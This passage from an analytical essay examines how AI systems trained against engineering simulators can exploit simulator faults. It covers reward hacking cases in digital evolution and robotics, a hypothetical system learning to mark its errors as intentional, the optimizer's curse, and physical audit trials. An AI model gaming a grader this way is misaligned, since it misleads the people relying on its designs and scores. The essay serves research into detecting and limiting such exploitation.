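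Song's example is a pipe that passes through a wall. Checking software reports a clash because the two solid objects overlap and the geometry does not record whether the pipe is supposed to be there. Song proposes a text format that lists the parts, how they fit together and where they go. A program can then check the design against rules, for example that the equipment in a rack does not draw more power than its supply can deliver. In a trial on a rack of telecommunications equipment, the program applied 30 rules in under 200 milliseconds. It found all 15 errors Song had planted and raised no false alarms.

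Training worked for lenses, rockets and neutron guides once they had such a format, which gives this view some support. But NeutronGym also contains evidence that a format is not enough. Ding and Do asked seven language models to rebuild published instruments from their specifications. McStas files are text that a computer can check and run, yet the best model succeeded in only 7 of 16 tasks. Song claims only that current models could not improve without a checkable format, not that they could design complex systems. To test the hypothesis, Song proposes giving the same model the same tasks with and without feedback from the checker, but has not yet trained an AI system this way.

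Song's checks also involve no physics. They leave heat, airflow and structural strength to later simulation, so a rack could pass every rule and still overheat. The checker also does not report a clash between two parts if they are marked in the design as meant to meet, so a system trained on the checks might learn to mark its mistakes as intentional.

### The identity argument

The case for treating a simulator's score as outcome supervision runs as follows:

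1. The simulator grades the finished design.
2. The grade does not depend on how the system found the design.
3. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns high grades.
4. Some designs earn high grades through a fault in the grader, without doing the job.
5. Training therefore rewards the system for finding such designs, just as it would if a physical trial with the same fault supplied the grades.

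Developers often intend the second premise to be true. Cai, Utkarsh and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics*, trained language models to write programs that solve equations for heat, waves and fluid flow. Their grader runs each program and compares its output with a reference solution, regardless of the numerical method used. The model is therefore free to combine methods in new ways, but a bad method that happens to give good numbers earns full marks.

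*Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* (2026) uses a block sliding on a movable wedge to illustrate the problem. A model earns its reward if its answer is within 5% of the simulator's. For some questions, a model can wrongly treat the block and wedge as a single object and still get the right number. The researchers removed these questions from the training set, which reduced the opportunities for shortcuts, but the training remained outcome-based because they still did not grade the reasoning.

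The leaking beam supports the fourth and fifth premises. Nothing suggests that McStas had the physics wrong, and a real detector would presumably have counted the leaked neutrons too. A physical trial with the same scoring rule would therefore have given the same useless instrument a high score. A score that measures the wrong thing in a simulator will also do so on a test bench, although only the simulator can get the physics wrong as well.

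### What changes when the trial is simulated

The most obvious difference is that a simulated attempt has no physical consequences. A simulated generator can explode a thousand times without hurting anyone, which is a large practical advantage. It does not weaken the argument, because none of the premises mentions consequences. (Whether a system trained this way could affect anything outside the simulation is a separate question.)

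A simulator lets developers run far more attempts than physical trials do, which makes exploitation more likely, because training can strengthen only tricks that the system tries. Suppose it tries a certain trick once in 10,000 attempts. With twenty prototypes, the chance that the trick appears at all is 0.2%. With 100,000 simulations, it is almost certain to appear, probably about ten times. In this respect, model-based supervision could be riskier than outcome-based supervision with a few physical trials.

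Developers can also inspect every quantity in a simulation. Counts from a real detector don't distinguish leaked neutrons from scattered ones, but a program that traces each neutron could record its path. After finding the leak, Ding and Do added a geometric check that rejects designs whose direct beam would miss the beamstop. This changed the incentive, but only because they knew what to look for and included the check in the grade. A simulated stress value has no effect on training if nobody reads it and no formula uses it.

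Rerunning a design under other conditions also takes little compute. Ding and Do repeated the simulations for the 230 guides that had passed, using three new sets of random neutrons. About 80% passed every time and 5% failed all three. Most of the failures were near the edge of the permitted error, so luck in the original simulation explains them better than a serious fault does. A developer could reward only designs that pass every repeat. But repeats share the simulator's omissions. NeutronGym's simulations leave out gravity, so repeating them with new neutrons would not expose a design that gravity spoils.

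The last difference is that a simulator's faults stay the same until somebody changes the program. A developer can search for them before training and repair them permanently, which isn't possible with a human judge's occasional lapses. However, a fault that remains rewards the same trick every time. An unreliable sensor might overrate a weak generator in one test out of twenty, while a missing term in a simulator's equation overrates it in all of them, which makes the error a much more consistent training signal.

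These differences make faults easier for developers to find and repair, but they do not change the incentive. The argument that a simulator's score is outcome supervision in disguise is therefore right about incentives, though it would be wrong about evidence, because a simulated score is not an outcome signal and cannot be used to detect errors in the simulator itself.

The argument also doesn't cover all training on simulated results, because such training need not reward an early step for its effect on a later grade. Ding and Do trained each of their model's proposals only on its own simulated result, so the model could not learn to accept a worse result in one turn for a better one later. The lens and rocket models each received their score for a single complete answer. Training could still reward all of these models for exploiting the grader, but not for schemes that unfold over several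 graded steps.

### When a simulator checks single steps

One way to grade a step with a simulator is to have the system complete the design several times from that point and average the simulated scores. This is still outcome-based supervision, applied one step at a time, because the grade depends on everything that follows the step.

Alternatively, they can check the step alone. For the proposal to raise the magnet's field to 12 tesla, a simulator could compute the stress in the steel case and reject the step if the stress exceeded a limit. Later results would not affect the grade, so this check could serve as the immediate reward in MONA.

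The stress check is still a small outcome test, because it grades the steel case and not the reasoning behind the design. Programs of this kind divide the steel into small blocks, and they can miss a peak of stress at a sharp corner if the blocks are too large. A system trained on the check could learn to put the case's sharpest corners where the blocks are largest. A program that checked whether the system had used the right formula and squared the field correctly would be judging the process.

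### Approval wrapped around a search

The supervision is hardest to classify when a judge approves a proposal that a simulator helped to find. In *Bridging Language and Physics*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used language models this way to design flexible robots that move by pulling on tendons. A simulator tests each design for faults such as colliding parts, and one of the models revises it until it is stable. Another language model then judges whether the design makes sense for the task, and a human engineer may add comments. Of the designs, 96.2% passed the simulator's feasibility check, but only 26.7% could do their task after the researchers trained a controller for each. They built three of the robots, and all three worked.

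Chen and colleagues did not train the designing model on these verdicts. Suppose a developer did, and let the system search for much longer. The system simulates 5,000 magnets overnight and proposes the one with the highest score. An auditor grades the proposal before anyone builds the magnet, and the magnet's measured performance never affects training. This satisfies Karnofsky's scheme, and at the level of the whole project it is process-based supervision. Within the design step, though, the simulated score determines which magnet the auditor sees.

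Here is how much that can matter, with invented numbers. One magnet in 1,000 exploits a fault in the simulator so well that it outscores every honest design. If the system proposed a magnet at random, the auditor would meet a gamed one 0.1% of the time. If it proposes the best of 5,000, the chance is

$$1 - 0.999^{5000} \approx 99.3\%$$

Even if the auditor rejects 60% of gamed designs and approves all the others, about 98% of the approved magnets will be gamed. This can happen even if the system is not deceptive or reward-seeking. The stored leaks in NeutronGym came from an ordinary search program that only optimized the score.

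Training adds a second problem if high simulated scores impress the auditor. Approval then rises with the score, so training rewards the system for anything that raises the score, including choosing simulator settings that hide a weakness.

An auditor can restore some of the protection by grading the search as well as the winning design. The record of the search would show which settings the system chose, how far the winner outscored more familiar designs, and whether it still outscored them in a finer calculation. Spending five minutes on each of the 5,000 magnets would take more than 400 hours, but an auditor could approve the search plan beforehand and inspect a few of the best designs afterwards.

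The following names fit what each arrangement rewards:

| Arrangement | Name it deserves | What training can reward |
|---|---|---|
| A simulator scores the finished design | Outcome-based and model-based | Any design that scores well, for whatever reason |
| A simulator scores each step by completing the design from there | Outcome-based and model-based, despite the step grades | Any effect of the step on the final simulated score |
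| A simulator checks each step, and later results do not count | Model-based, with small outcome tests | Exploiting the check at that step |
| A judge approves each step and the reasoning for it | Process-based | Whatever looks right to the judge |
| A judge approves the winner of a long simulator search | Process-based for the project, outcome-based inside the search | Designs that score well and also look right to the judge |

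In the last arrangement, how much of the process the auditor supervises depends on the size of each step. If a single step contains the whole design of a magnet, the auditor is reviewing a finished product, and approving it before construction protects against little more than the faults an expert can see.

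## How optimisation finds a simulator's errors

A developer who builds the design with the highest simulated score should expect it to perform worse than the simulator predicted, even if the simulator is right on average and nobody is trying to exploit it. In a large search, the top design usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because the simulator overestimates it.

### Why the winner disappoints

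Suppose a design has a true quality $V$, which a physical trial would measure, and a simulated score

$$S = V + E$$

where $E$ is the simulator error. To keep the mathematics simple, let $V$ and $E$ be independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves) with an average of zero. The variance of $V$ is 1 and the variance of $E$ is $s^2$, so $s$ is the typical error measured against the typical spread in quality.

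The developer sees $S$ and wants to know $V$. For normal distributions, the expected quality is the score multiplied by the covariance of $V$ and $S$ and divided by the variance of $S$. The covariance is 1, because the error has nothing to do with the quality, and the variance of $S$ is $1 + s^2$. This gives

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S] = \frac{S}{1+s^2}$$

With $s = 1$, error makes up half of any score on average. The highest of 100,000 draws from a normal distribution lies about 4.4 standard deviations above the mean. The scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the best simulated score is about 6.2, and the design with that score has a true quality of about 3.1.

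| Typical error $s$ | Best simulated score of 100,000 | True quality of that design |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 0.5 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 9.8 | 2.0 |

A less accurate simulator gives the winning design a higher score, even though the design is actually worse. A longer search also widens the gap between the winner's score and its true value. With $s = 1$, the best of twenty designs scores about 2.6 but has a true value of 1.3, a gap of 1.3 compared with 3.1 for the longer search. Under these assumptions, though, a longer search always finds a better design.

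*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect in business decisions and showed that it occurs even when the estimates are unbiased. In its simplest example, three options are worth exactly zero and each estimate has a standard error of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, but more slowly than the paper first reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) traced the mistake to the paper's simulation. For options one unit apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22.

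### When a few errors are enormous

Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution. Suppose instead that the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^3$ for any $t$ greater than 1. Half the designs still have errors below 1.3, but among 100,000 designs the largest error is typically around 50, while the best true quality is still only 4.4. The design with the highest simulator score almost always has a very large error, and its expected quality is about 0.08, barely above average. If there were only twenty designs, the highest-scoring one would have an expected quality of a little more than 1.

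*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve. If errors are heavy-tailed enough compared with true quality, the average quality of designs scoring above a threshold falls back to the average for all designs as the threshold rises. If errors have thin enough tails and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of designs above the threshold rises without limit.

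Both theorems assume that error and quality are independent, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably false in practice. They also measured the scores two reward models gave to tens of thousands of pieces of text, and found mostly thin tails. Those models grade language, and random samples provide little evidence about the most extreme cases.

Engineering simulators plausibly have errors of both kinds. A slightly wrong value for the strength of steel shifts every score a little. A calculation that breaks down can return almost any number, so even if this happens for only one design in 100,000, that design can get the best score and be selected.

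### Luck and learnable faults

In the examples so far, the simulator only ranked designs that already existed. An evolutionary algorithm or an AI system in training uses earlier scores to choose what to try next, so it can move towards a fault that random sampling would almost never reach. Suppose exploiting the fault requires ten settings to be exactly right, and each setting has ten possible values. Random designs would get all ten right about once in ten billion attempts. If each correct setting raises the score slightly, a search that adjusts one setting at a time needs at most 100 simulations.

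Simulator errors that favour a result by chance mostly just reduce the performance the developer gets, because an AI system learns nothing from them that it can use on the next task. Repeatable faults can train the system to exploit the simulator habitually. A language model may even have read the simulator's manual and list of known bugs, and could try exploiting those bugs first.

### Free energy for simulated creatures

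The best-known examples come from digital evolution, in which a program makes random changes to designs and breeds from the highest-scoring ones. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects researchers' first-hand accounts of them.

In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved creatures made of blocks to swim in a simulated fluid. Some of them learned to twitch small body parts very fast, which drove them through the water at impossible speeds. The simulator used Euler's method, which assumes that velocities and forces stay constant during each short time step. For a weight on a spring, this method multiplies the energy at every step by

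$$1 + (\omega\,\Delta t)^2$$

where $\omega$ is the frequency of the vibration in radians per second and $\Delta t$ is the length of the step. With steps of 0.01 seconds, a vibration at 1 radian per second gains about 1% in energy in a second, which nobody would notice. At 10 radians per second, the energy grows by 170%. Sims's creatures were more complicated than a spring, but they profited from the same kind of error.

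A later team evolved soft robots in a simulator that took longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, to save computing time. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. Between these long steps, their feet sank into the ground, and the simulator pushed them out with a force that sent them vibrating across the floor. The team had to increase the robots' minimum size and change how the program calculated its time steps.

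In a 1997 project closer to ordinary engineering, Robert Feldt evolved a controller for the cable that stops aircraft as they land on a carrier. Almost perfect solutions appeared suspiciously early. They applied a force so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory and rolled over to zero, and the simulator then recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot.

Fixing one error in a simulator may only lead the optimiser to another. William Punch and a group of physicists used a program to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and it put all the atoms at the same point in space. After the physicists corrected their model, the program found a different way to violate physics, and the physicists gave up on the collaboration.

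Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions, favouring memorable ones, so the collection doesn't show how often such exploits occur. Some of the absurd designs involved no simulator error. One evolved optical system performed twice as well as earlier solutions but contained a lens more than 20 metres thick, which the specification had not forbidden.

### A surrogate outside its data

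Surrogates have a more predictable weakness, because they learn from a limited set of examples. Suppose a generator's power depends on the current $x$ in its coils:

$$P = 10x - x^2$$

The power peaks at 25 kilowatts when $x$ is 5, then falls as the coils overheat, and reaches zero when $x$ is 10. A company measured the power at currents of 1, 2 and 3 and got 9, 16 and 21 kilowatts. The best-fitting straight line is within 0.7 kilowatts of each measurement. A search for the highest predicted power at any current up to 10 returns 10, where the line predicts 63 kilowatts and the generator produces nothing.

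The surrogate would pass any test that used currents between 1 and 3. It fails because the search moves to a region where nobody has tested it. Real surrogates have thousands of inputs, so a design can differ from the training examples in ways that are much harder to notice than a high current.

### A reward that left a robot standing still

Robotics offers a direct comparison between simulated and physical results. Eureka is a method in which a language model writes reward functions, a program trains a robot controller on each of them in simulation, and the best simulated result guides the next attempt. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, tried it on a small four-legged robot that was supposed to walk at 2 metres per second along a five-metre track. They also tested an improved method of their own:

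| How the researchers trained the controller | Real speed (m/s) |
|---|---|
| Eureka's reward | 0.00 |
| Human-designed reward, with randomised physics | 1.32 |
| Reward with safety terms, without randomised physics | 1.21 |
| Reward with safety terms, with well-chosen randomised physics | 1.66 on average |
| Reward with safety terms, with poorly chosen randomised physics | 0.09 |

Ma and colleagues explain that a controller can often raise its simulated score by overexerting the motors or moving unnaturally. Their safety instruction, which asked the language model to reward stable, smooth movement as well as speed, raised the real speed from zero to 1.21 metres per second before they randomised anything. The scoring rule was therefore a large part of the problem, and the zero does not measure simulator error alone. Eureka's reward did not penalise strain on the motors, and strain had too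 few bad consequences in the simulation to discourage it.

The 16 controllers averaged 1.66 metres per second, and the best reached 1.83. The researchers could identify the best one only by testing all 16 on the real robot, because each had trained under different simulated conditions and their scores in simulation were not comparable. The average is the fairer figure because 1.83 was chosen as the highest of 16 results.

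A newer model still leaves gaps in rewards written this way. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) used Claude 4.5 Sonnet and gives the example of a robot that is told to trot but pulls itself along with its front legs while its hind legs drag. In the paper's simulations, a controller trained on Eureka's reward for a canter scored 0.8% for footfalls in the right pattern. Such failures are at least visible on video. But researchers rarely measure whether a simulated success carries over to hardware, according to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that write programs for robots, laboratories and industrial controllers.

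### The ignition shots of 2012

The National Ignition Facility in California fires lasers into a small metal cylinder that contains a capsule of frozen hydrogen fuel. The heated cylinder gives off X-rays, which blast away the outside of the capsule and drive the fuel inwards. At ignition, the fusion reactions heat the fuel enough to spread through it. Physicists relied heavily on simulations to design the capsules, because they could fire only a limited number of shots.

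In July 2012, the Department of Energy's *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* reported that the best simulation codes had predicted ignition, or at least substantial heating from fusion. The campaign's main measure of progress was 0.1, on a scale where 1 meant a release of one megajoule. The reviewers praised the laser and the measurements, and blamed the shortfall on targets that did not behave as the codes predicted. An official, Deeney, told Physics Today in *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility's failure to achieve ignition* that the schedule had depended on the codes being a good guide.

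The size of the gap between predicted and measured energy yield does not show whether selection caused it. Clark, Hinkel and colleagues found that simulations usually predicted five to ten times the measured yield (*Detailed implosion modeling of deuterium-tritium layered experiments on the National Ignition Facility*, 2012). Selection alone could produce a fivefold gap. Suppose physicists chose the design with the highest predicted yield from 1,000 equally good ones, and the simulator's errors were independent across designs and typically a factor of 1.6 either way. That prediction would be about five times too high.

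Lucky errors, however, should mostly disappear when the design changes. Clark and colleagues simulated seven shots that differed in their laser pulses, cylinder materials and capsule composition. They put in the measured roughness of each capsule and adjusted the X-rays until the simulated implosion matched the observed speed and timing. The predicted yields were still far too high across the whole set. This points to a bias $b$ that the designs have in common:

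$$S = V + b + E, \qquad \mathbb{E}[V \mid S] = \frac{S-b}{1+s^2}$$

Selection makes $E$ large for the winning design, but $b$ is present even for a design picked at random. Later shots also fit this explanation. *The first cryogenic DT layered, beryllium capsule implosion* (2017) describes a 2015 shot that used a different capsule material and produced 29% of the yield that physicists calculated afterwards from the shot's conditions.

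Model error is therefore the better explanation, but optimisation probably made its effects worse. A capsule with a thinner shell implodes faster, which should help ignition until shell material starts to mix with the fuel. The designers assumed that the X-rays could strip the shell down to 0.28 milligrams before mixing became a problem. In the experiments, mixing began at about 0.40 milligrams, and yields dropped sharply above 300 kilometres per second, well short of the planned 370. Designs close to the mixing limit looked best in the simulations, but the simulations put that limit in the wrong place. In such a case, the changes that seem to improve a design also take it to where the simulator is most wrong.

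Adding newly identified effects to the models has since closed much of the gap, according to Osolin's *New NIF Implosion Models Reduce Discrepancies* (2015). The facility now achieves ignition routinely, but the fusion reactions still peak 400 to 700 trillionths of a second later than simulations predict, according to *Resolving discrepancies in bang-time predictions for indirect-drive ICF experiments on the NIF* (2025). Physicists reduce the simulated X-rays to make the times match. *Integrated Radiation-Magneto-Hydrodynamic Simulations of Magnetized Burning Plasmas. I. Magnetizing Ignition-Class Designs* (2026) still adjusts the laser power with multipliers, and leaves one simulated yield 44% above the measured one, partly to save time on tuning. A simulator can evidently help design successful experiments even when its predictions are inaccurate.

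### Discounting doubtful scores

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to replace each score with the true quality it implies. In the first example, this means halving every score. The developer then has realistic expectations but still builds the same design, because halving all the scores does not change their order.

The adjustment can change the choice when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose an unfamiliar magnet scores 6 with a typical error of 2, and a familiar one scores 4 with a typical error of 0.5. Their expected qualities are $6/5 = 1.2$ and $4/1.25 = 3.2$, so the familiar magnet is the better choice. An uncertainty penalty similarly subtracts more from less reliable scores.

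Both methods need an estimate of the error, which the scores alone cannot provide because their spread gives only the total, $1 + s^2$, and not how much of it is error. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistics blog post, notes that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates such spreads from many cases together. This analysis still needs some information about true quality to separate the error from the rest of the spread.

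Developers often estimate a surrogate's uncertainty by training several versions and measuring how much their predictions differ. In the coil example, the three lines through different pairs of measurements predict 56, 63 and 72 kilowatts at a current of 10. Their standard deviation is 8, and subtracting three times that from their average still leaves about 40 kilowatts, although the generator produces none at that current. The versions agree because they are all straight lines, and none of them was fitted to data from high currents.

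Trabucco and colleagues took a more direct approach in *Conservative Objective Models* (2021). They searched for designs that a surrogate scored highly, then trained the surrogate to give them lower scores relative to the designs in its data. This makes the search less likely to choose designs that the surrogate overrates because they are unlike its data, but it also lowers the scores of new designs that really are better.

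Putting a ceiling on the score takes fewer resources. In the heavy-tailed example, about 2,800 of the 100,000 designs score above 4. If every score above 4 counted as 4, the developer would have to choose among those designs at random, and the average choice would have a true quality of about 1.1 instead of 0.08. With thin-tailed errors, the same ceiling would discard useful information about the best designs. Training can also still reward exploiting a fault if that is the easiest way to reach the ceiling.

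### Several simulators and varied conditions

Averaging two simulators with independent errors halves the variance of the error. With $s = 1$, this raises the true quality of the best-scoring design out of 100,000 from 3.1 to 3.6. If the two simulators' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the quality rises only to about 3.2.

Using the lower of the two scores is a better defence against very large errors. With the earlier heavy-tailed distribution, the chance that two independent simulators both overrate a design by more than $t$ is $1/t^6$, so the largest shared error among 100,000 designs is typically about 7 instead of 50. But simulators often share equations, material data and assumptions about what can be left out, so a second simulator offers little protection against an effect that both omit. The ignition reviewers criticised the field's leading codes as a group, which suggests that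 the codes' errors were far from independent.

Developers can also randomise conditions such as friction, weight and motor strength inside one simulator during training. A controller that depends on one exact value of friction will then fail often enough to lose reward. Ma and colleagues raised their robot's average speed from 1.21 to 1.66 metres per second with well-chosen variation. They picked the ranges by changing one quantity at a time and checking when an earlier controller stopped working in simulation. When the language model chose the ranges without that information, 15 of the 16 controllers moved so violently or jerkily that the researchers recorded their speed as zero.

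Randomisation can sometimes compensate for physics that the simulator leaves out. Ma and colleagues trained the robot to balance on a yoga ball in a simulator that treated the ball as rigid, but they varied its bounciness and other properties. In the laboratory, the real robot, loosely strapped to a support, stayed on the soft ball for an average of 15 seconds, compared with 11 seconds in the more difficult simulated conditions. This worked because ordinary changes in bounciness and friction substituted well enough for the ball's softness. But varying the conditions, like repeating the simulation, cannot expose an effect that every version leaves out, such as fatigue in a magnet's steel.

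### Staying where the simulator is reliable

In the coil example, a company could forbid currents above 3. The search would then choose 3, where the surrogate predicts 21.3 kilowatts and the generator delivers 21. The limit would prevent the disaster but also exclude the best design, which needs a current of 5.

For language models, developers often use a softer limit, a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's choices have moved from those of an earlier version. Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. In the example above, a system could behave normally except once in 100,000 attempts, when it produces a design with an error of more than a million. Its average score would rise by about 15, but the KL divergence would be only about 0.0003, because it is averaged over all attempts and the exploit is rare.

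*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave et al., 2022) describes how Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a neural network in simulation to control a tokamak, a machine that confines hot plasma in a ring with magnetic fields. The network set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils. The researchers used rewards and rules for ending an attempt early to keep the network away from conditions that the simulator modelled poorly. They also varied uncertain properties of the plasma during training. The network then ran on the real machine without further training and held the plasma in several different shapes.

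In 2023, Tracey and colleagues reported in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* that improved training made the plasma's shape up to 65% more accurate in simulation. New experiments on the same machine supported the simulated results. In 2025, DeepMind announced a partnership with Commonwealth Fusion Systems to apply its simulation and control methods to SPARC, a tokamak then under construction.

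The 2022 controller is good evidence that a system can learn in an imperfect simulator and still work on real hardware. But its developers were controlling a machine that physicists had operated for decades, so they had a good idea of where the simulator was inaccurate. A company designing a new kind of generator has no such operating history, and the designs it most wants to find may be unlike any that anyone has tested.

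## Spending scarce physical trials on audits

The company with 20 prototypes could let a simulator supply all 100,000 training grades, then build 20 of the trained system's designs and compare their measured performance with their simulated scores. These would be audit trials, meaning physical trials that check a simulator, a judge or a trained system instead of supplying routine training grades. Using the 20 trials as training grades would hardly affect training, but one failed audit can discredit the simulator that supplied all 100,000 grades.

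### What twenty tests can detect

Suppose a share $p$ of the trained system's designs are gamed, and a test always exposes a gamed design. If engineers test $k$ designs at random, the chance that they find at least one gamed design is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

| Share of designs that are gamed | Chance that 20 random tests find one | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Almost 100% | 2 |
| 20% | 99% | 14 |
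| 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 2,995 |

After twenty passes, the company can say with 95% confidence only that the gamed share of designs is below about 14%. If 14% were gamed, a random sample of twenty would still contain none of them about 5% of the time.

A system that relies on one exploit is much easier to catch. The network that learned to block the camera did so in 91.5% of cases, so two random tests would expose it 99.3% of the time. Audits work best against the exploits that training has strengthened most, and badly against those the system uses only for unusual briefs.

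Real tests also miss some gamed designs. If a test exposes a gamed design only half the time, the chance of catching a system that games 5% of its designs falls from 64% to 40%.

The company can learn more by recording the size of each simulator error as well as whether the generator works. Suppose the simulator overestimates power by 12 kilowatts on average, and the errors have a standard deviation of 10 kilowatts. With twenty random trials, the company could usually estimate that average to within about 5 kilowatts, which is enough to show that the simulator overestimates power. But the same trials would probably miss a fault that affects one design in 100.

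The company also has to decide when to test. If it waits until training has finished, it may discover that the system learned an exploit in the first week. It could instead test two designs at each of ten points during training. Once a system was gaming 90% of its designs, the next check would have a 99% chance of catching it. But if both designs pass, the company learns little about whether the system cheats less often, since two passes are compatible with a gamed share of up to 78%.

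### Choosing which designs to build

Testing a random sample of designs gives an unbiased estimate of how often the system's designs fail and how wrong the simulator is on average. But it uses most of the prototypes on ordinary designs, where the simulator may be adequate. Engineers looking for faults would rather test the designs most likely to have them, but this biases both estimates.

| How engineers choose | What they are likely to find | What the results get wrong |
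|---|---|---|
| At random | Common faults and the simulator's average error | Nothing on average, but the estimates are rough and miss rare faults |
| Highest simulated scores | Exploits and lucky errors in the designs the company would build | They overstate the simulator's optimism about ordinary designs |
| Largest disagreement between simulators | Faults that only one of the simulators has | They usually overstate the average error, and say little about errors the simulators share |
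| Farthest from past data | Failures of extrapolation | They overstate the average error if errors grow with distance |

The second row follows from the selection effect that makes a winning design perform worse than predicted. This bias is serious for a company that wants to know how good its simulator is in general, but not for one that will build only the top design.

Engineers can correct some of these biases if they make part of the choice at random and keep track of the probabilities. Suppose the system produces 1,000 designs. The company tests ten from the 100 with the highest scores and ten from the other 900, choosing at random within each group. Six of the top group turn out to be gamed and none of the others. The raw count suggests that 30% of all designs are gamed, but weighting each group by its size gives

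$$0.1 \times 60\% + 0.9 \times 0\% = 6\%$$

The company has found the exploit and has a fair estimate of how common it is. The estimate is still rough, because ten passes in the larger group are compatible with up to 26% of that group being gamed.

Distance from past data is a less reliable guide to prediction error than it seems. Liu, Shen and Li (2026), in *Physical-state supervision for design-only Gaussian process surrogates of implosion simulations*, trained surrogates on simulated fusion capsules to predict how much the fusion reactions' own heating would multiply a capsule's neutron output. The simplest version had a mean squared error of 0.204 on randomly chosen designs and 0.199 on designs from the outer part of the range, so distance did not make it worse. A better version, which first predicted the fuel's temperature, pressure and mass per unit area, had errors of 0.081 on random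 designs and 0.093 on outer ones. These errors are on a logarithmic scale, so a typical prediction on random designs was wrong by a factor of 2.8 with the simplest version and 1.9 with the better one.

The database contains no measured shots, so these figures measure only how well a surrogate copies its simulator. A surrogate that copied the simulator perfectly would share all its errors. Each of these simulations took about seven seconds, so developers can check a surrogate against its simulator thousands of times without building anything. They can then save their physical trials for checking the simulator.

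### Correcting a simulator with a few measurements

A failed prediction is more useful if it improves the next one. The standard statistical method for this comes from Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian calibration of computer models*, which they illustrated with data from a radiation release at Tomsk in Russia. Chkrebtii (2018), in *Computer experiments and discrepancy*, writes the model as

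$$y(x) = \rho\, m(x, \theta) + d(x) + \varepsilon$$

Here $y(x)$ is the measured result for design $x$, $m(x,\theta)$ is the simulator's prediction, and $\theta$ is an unknown physical quantity, such as the strength of a material. The factor $\rho$ scales the prediction, and $\varepsilon$ is measurement noise. The discrepancy $d(x)$ is the simulator error that remains even at the best value of $\theta$. It can vary between designs, but the method assumes that it usually changes smoothly, so measuring one design also provides information about similar designs.

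The earlier coil example shows what the method can and can't do. The generator's true power is $10x - x^2$ at current $x$, and measurements at currents of 1, 2 and 3 gave 9, 16 and 21 kilowatts. Suppose the simulator ignores overheating and predicts $\theta x$. The company has to choose $\theta$ and a discrepancy to go with it. These two choices both fit the measurements exactly:

| | $\theta = 7.4$ | $\theta = 10$ |
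|---|---|---|
| Discrepancy at currents of 1, 2 and 3 | 1.6, 1.2, −1.2 | −1, −4, −9 |
| Corrected prediction at 2.5 (true value 18.75) | 18.5 | 18.5 |
| Prediction at 10 if the discrepancy fades to zero (true value 0) | 74 | 100 |

The correct physical value of $\theta$ is 10, but we can't determine this from the measurements alone. *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (2026) calls this an identifiability issue, since different values of $\theta$ are compatible with the same observations. One proposed remedy defines the right $\theta$ as the one that brings the simulator closest to the physical process. This gives a single value, but not the physical one. If we use the three measurements to represent the process, the value is about 7.4.

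The two versions agree at a current of 2.5. This illustrates a finding in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (Tuo and Wu, 2017) that the method can be unstable when estimating physical quantities but is more robust when predicting what a machine will do. At a current of 10, neither version is useful. *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019) notes that observed data alone generally cannot reveal an unobserved systematic bias. An engineer who knows that coils overheat could include a growing loss in the method's prior assumptions. Without that knowledge, the correction works where the company has tested designs but fades where its AI system is most likely to search for high scores.

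### Correcting an average

Sometimes the company only needs to know how well its system's designs perform on average. Prediction-powered inference answers this kind of question by combining a few measurements with many cheap predictions. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who use machine-learning predictions in place of experiments, and noted that survey statisticians had long used a similar estimate. For an average, the calculation is

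$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{f}_N - (\bar{f}_n - \bar{Y}_n)$$

The term $\bar{f}_N$ is the average prediction for a large set of $N$ untested designs. The bracket is the average overestimate on $n$ designs that engineers have both simulated and built.

Suppose the simulator predicts an average output of 60 kilowatts for 100,000 generator designs. The company builds twenty more designs, chosen at random from the system's output. The simulator predicted an average of 62 kilowatts for these twenty, but they deliver 50. The simulator's predictions were too high by an average of 12 kilowatts, so the corrected average for the system's designs is 48 kilowatts.

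The correction removes the simulator's average bias, however large it is. The predictions also make the estimate more precise if they go up and down with the real results. A 95% confidence interval extends about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{f-Y}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_f^2}{N}}$$

on either side, where $\sigma_{f-Y}$ is the standard deviation of the simulator's errors and $\sigma_f$ that of its predictions. If measured power has a standard deviation of 20 kilowatts and the errors have one of 10, the interval is ±4.4 kilowatts, compared with ±8.8 from the twenty measurements alone. The company would need 80 prototypes to get the same precision without a simulator. (With only twenty trials, both intervals should be slightly wider than this formula gives.)

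Treating the 100,000 predictions as measurements would give a far narrower interval around the wrong number. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that people who plan studies this way underestimate how many real measurements they need.

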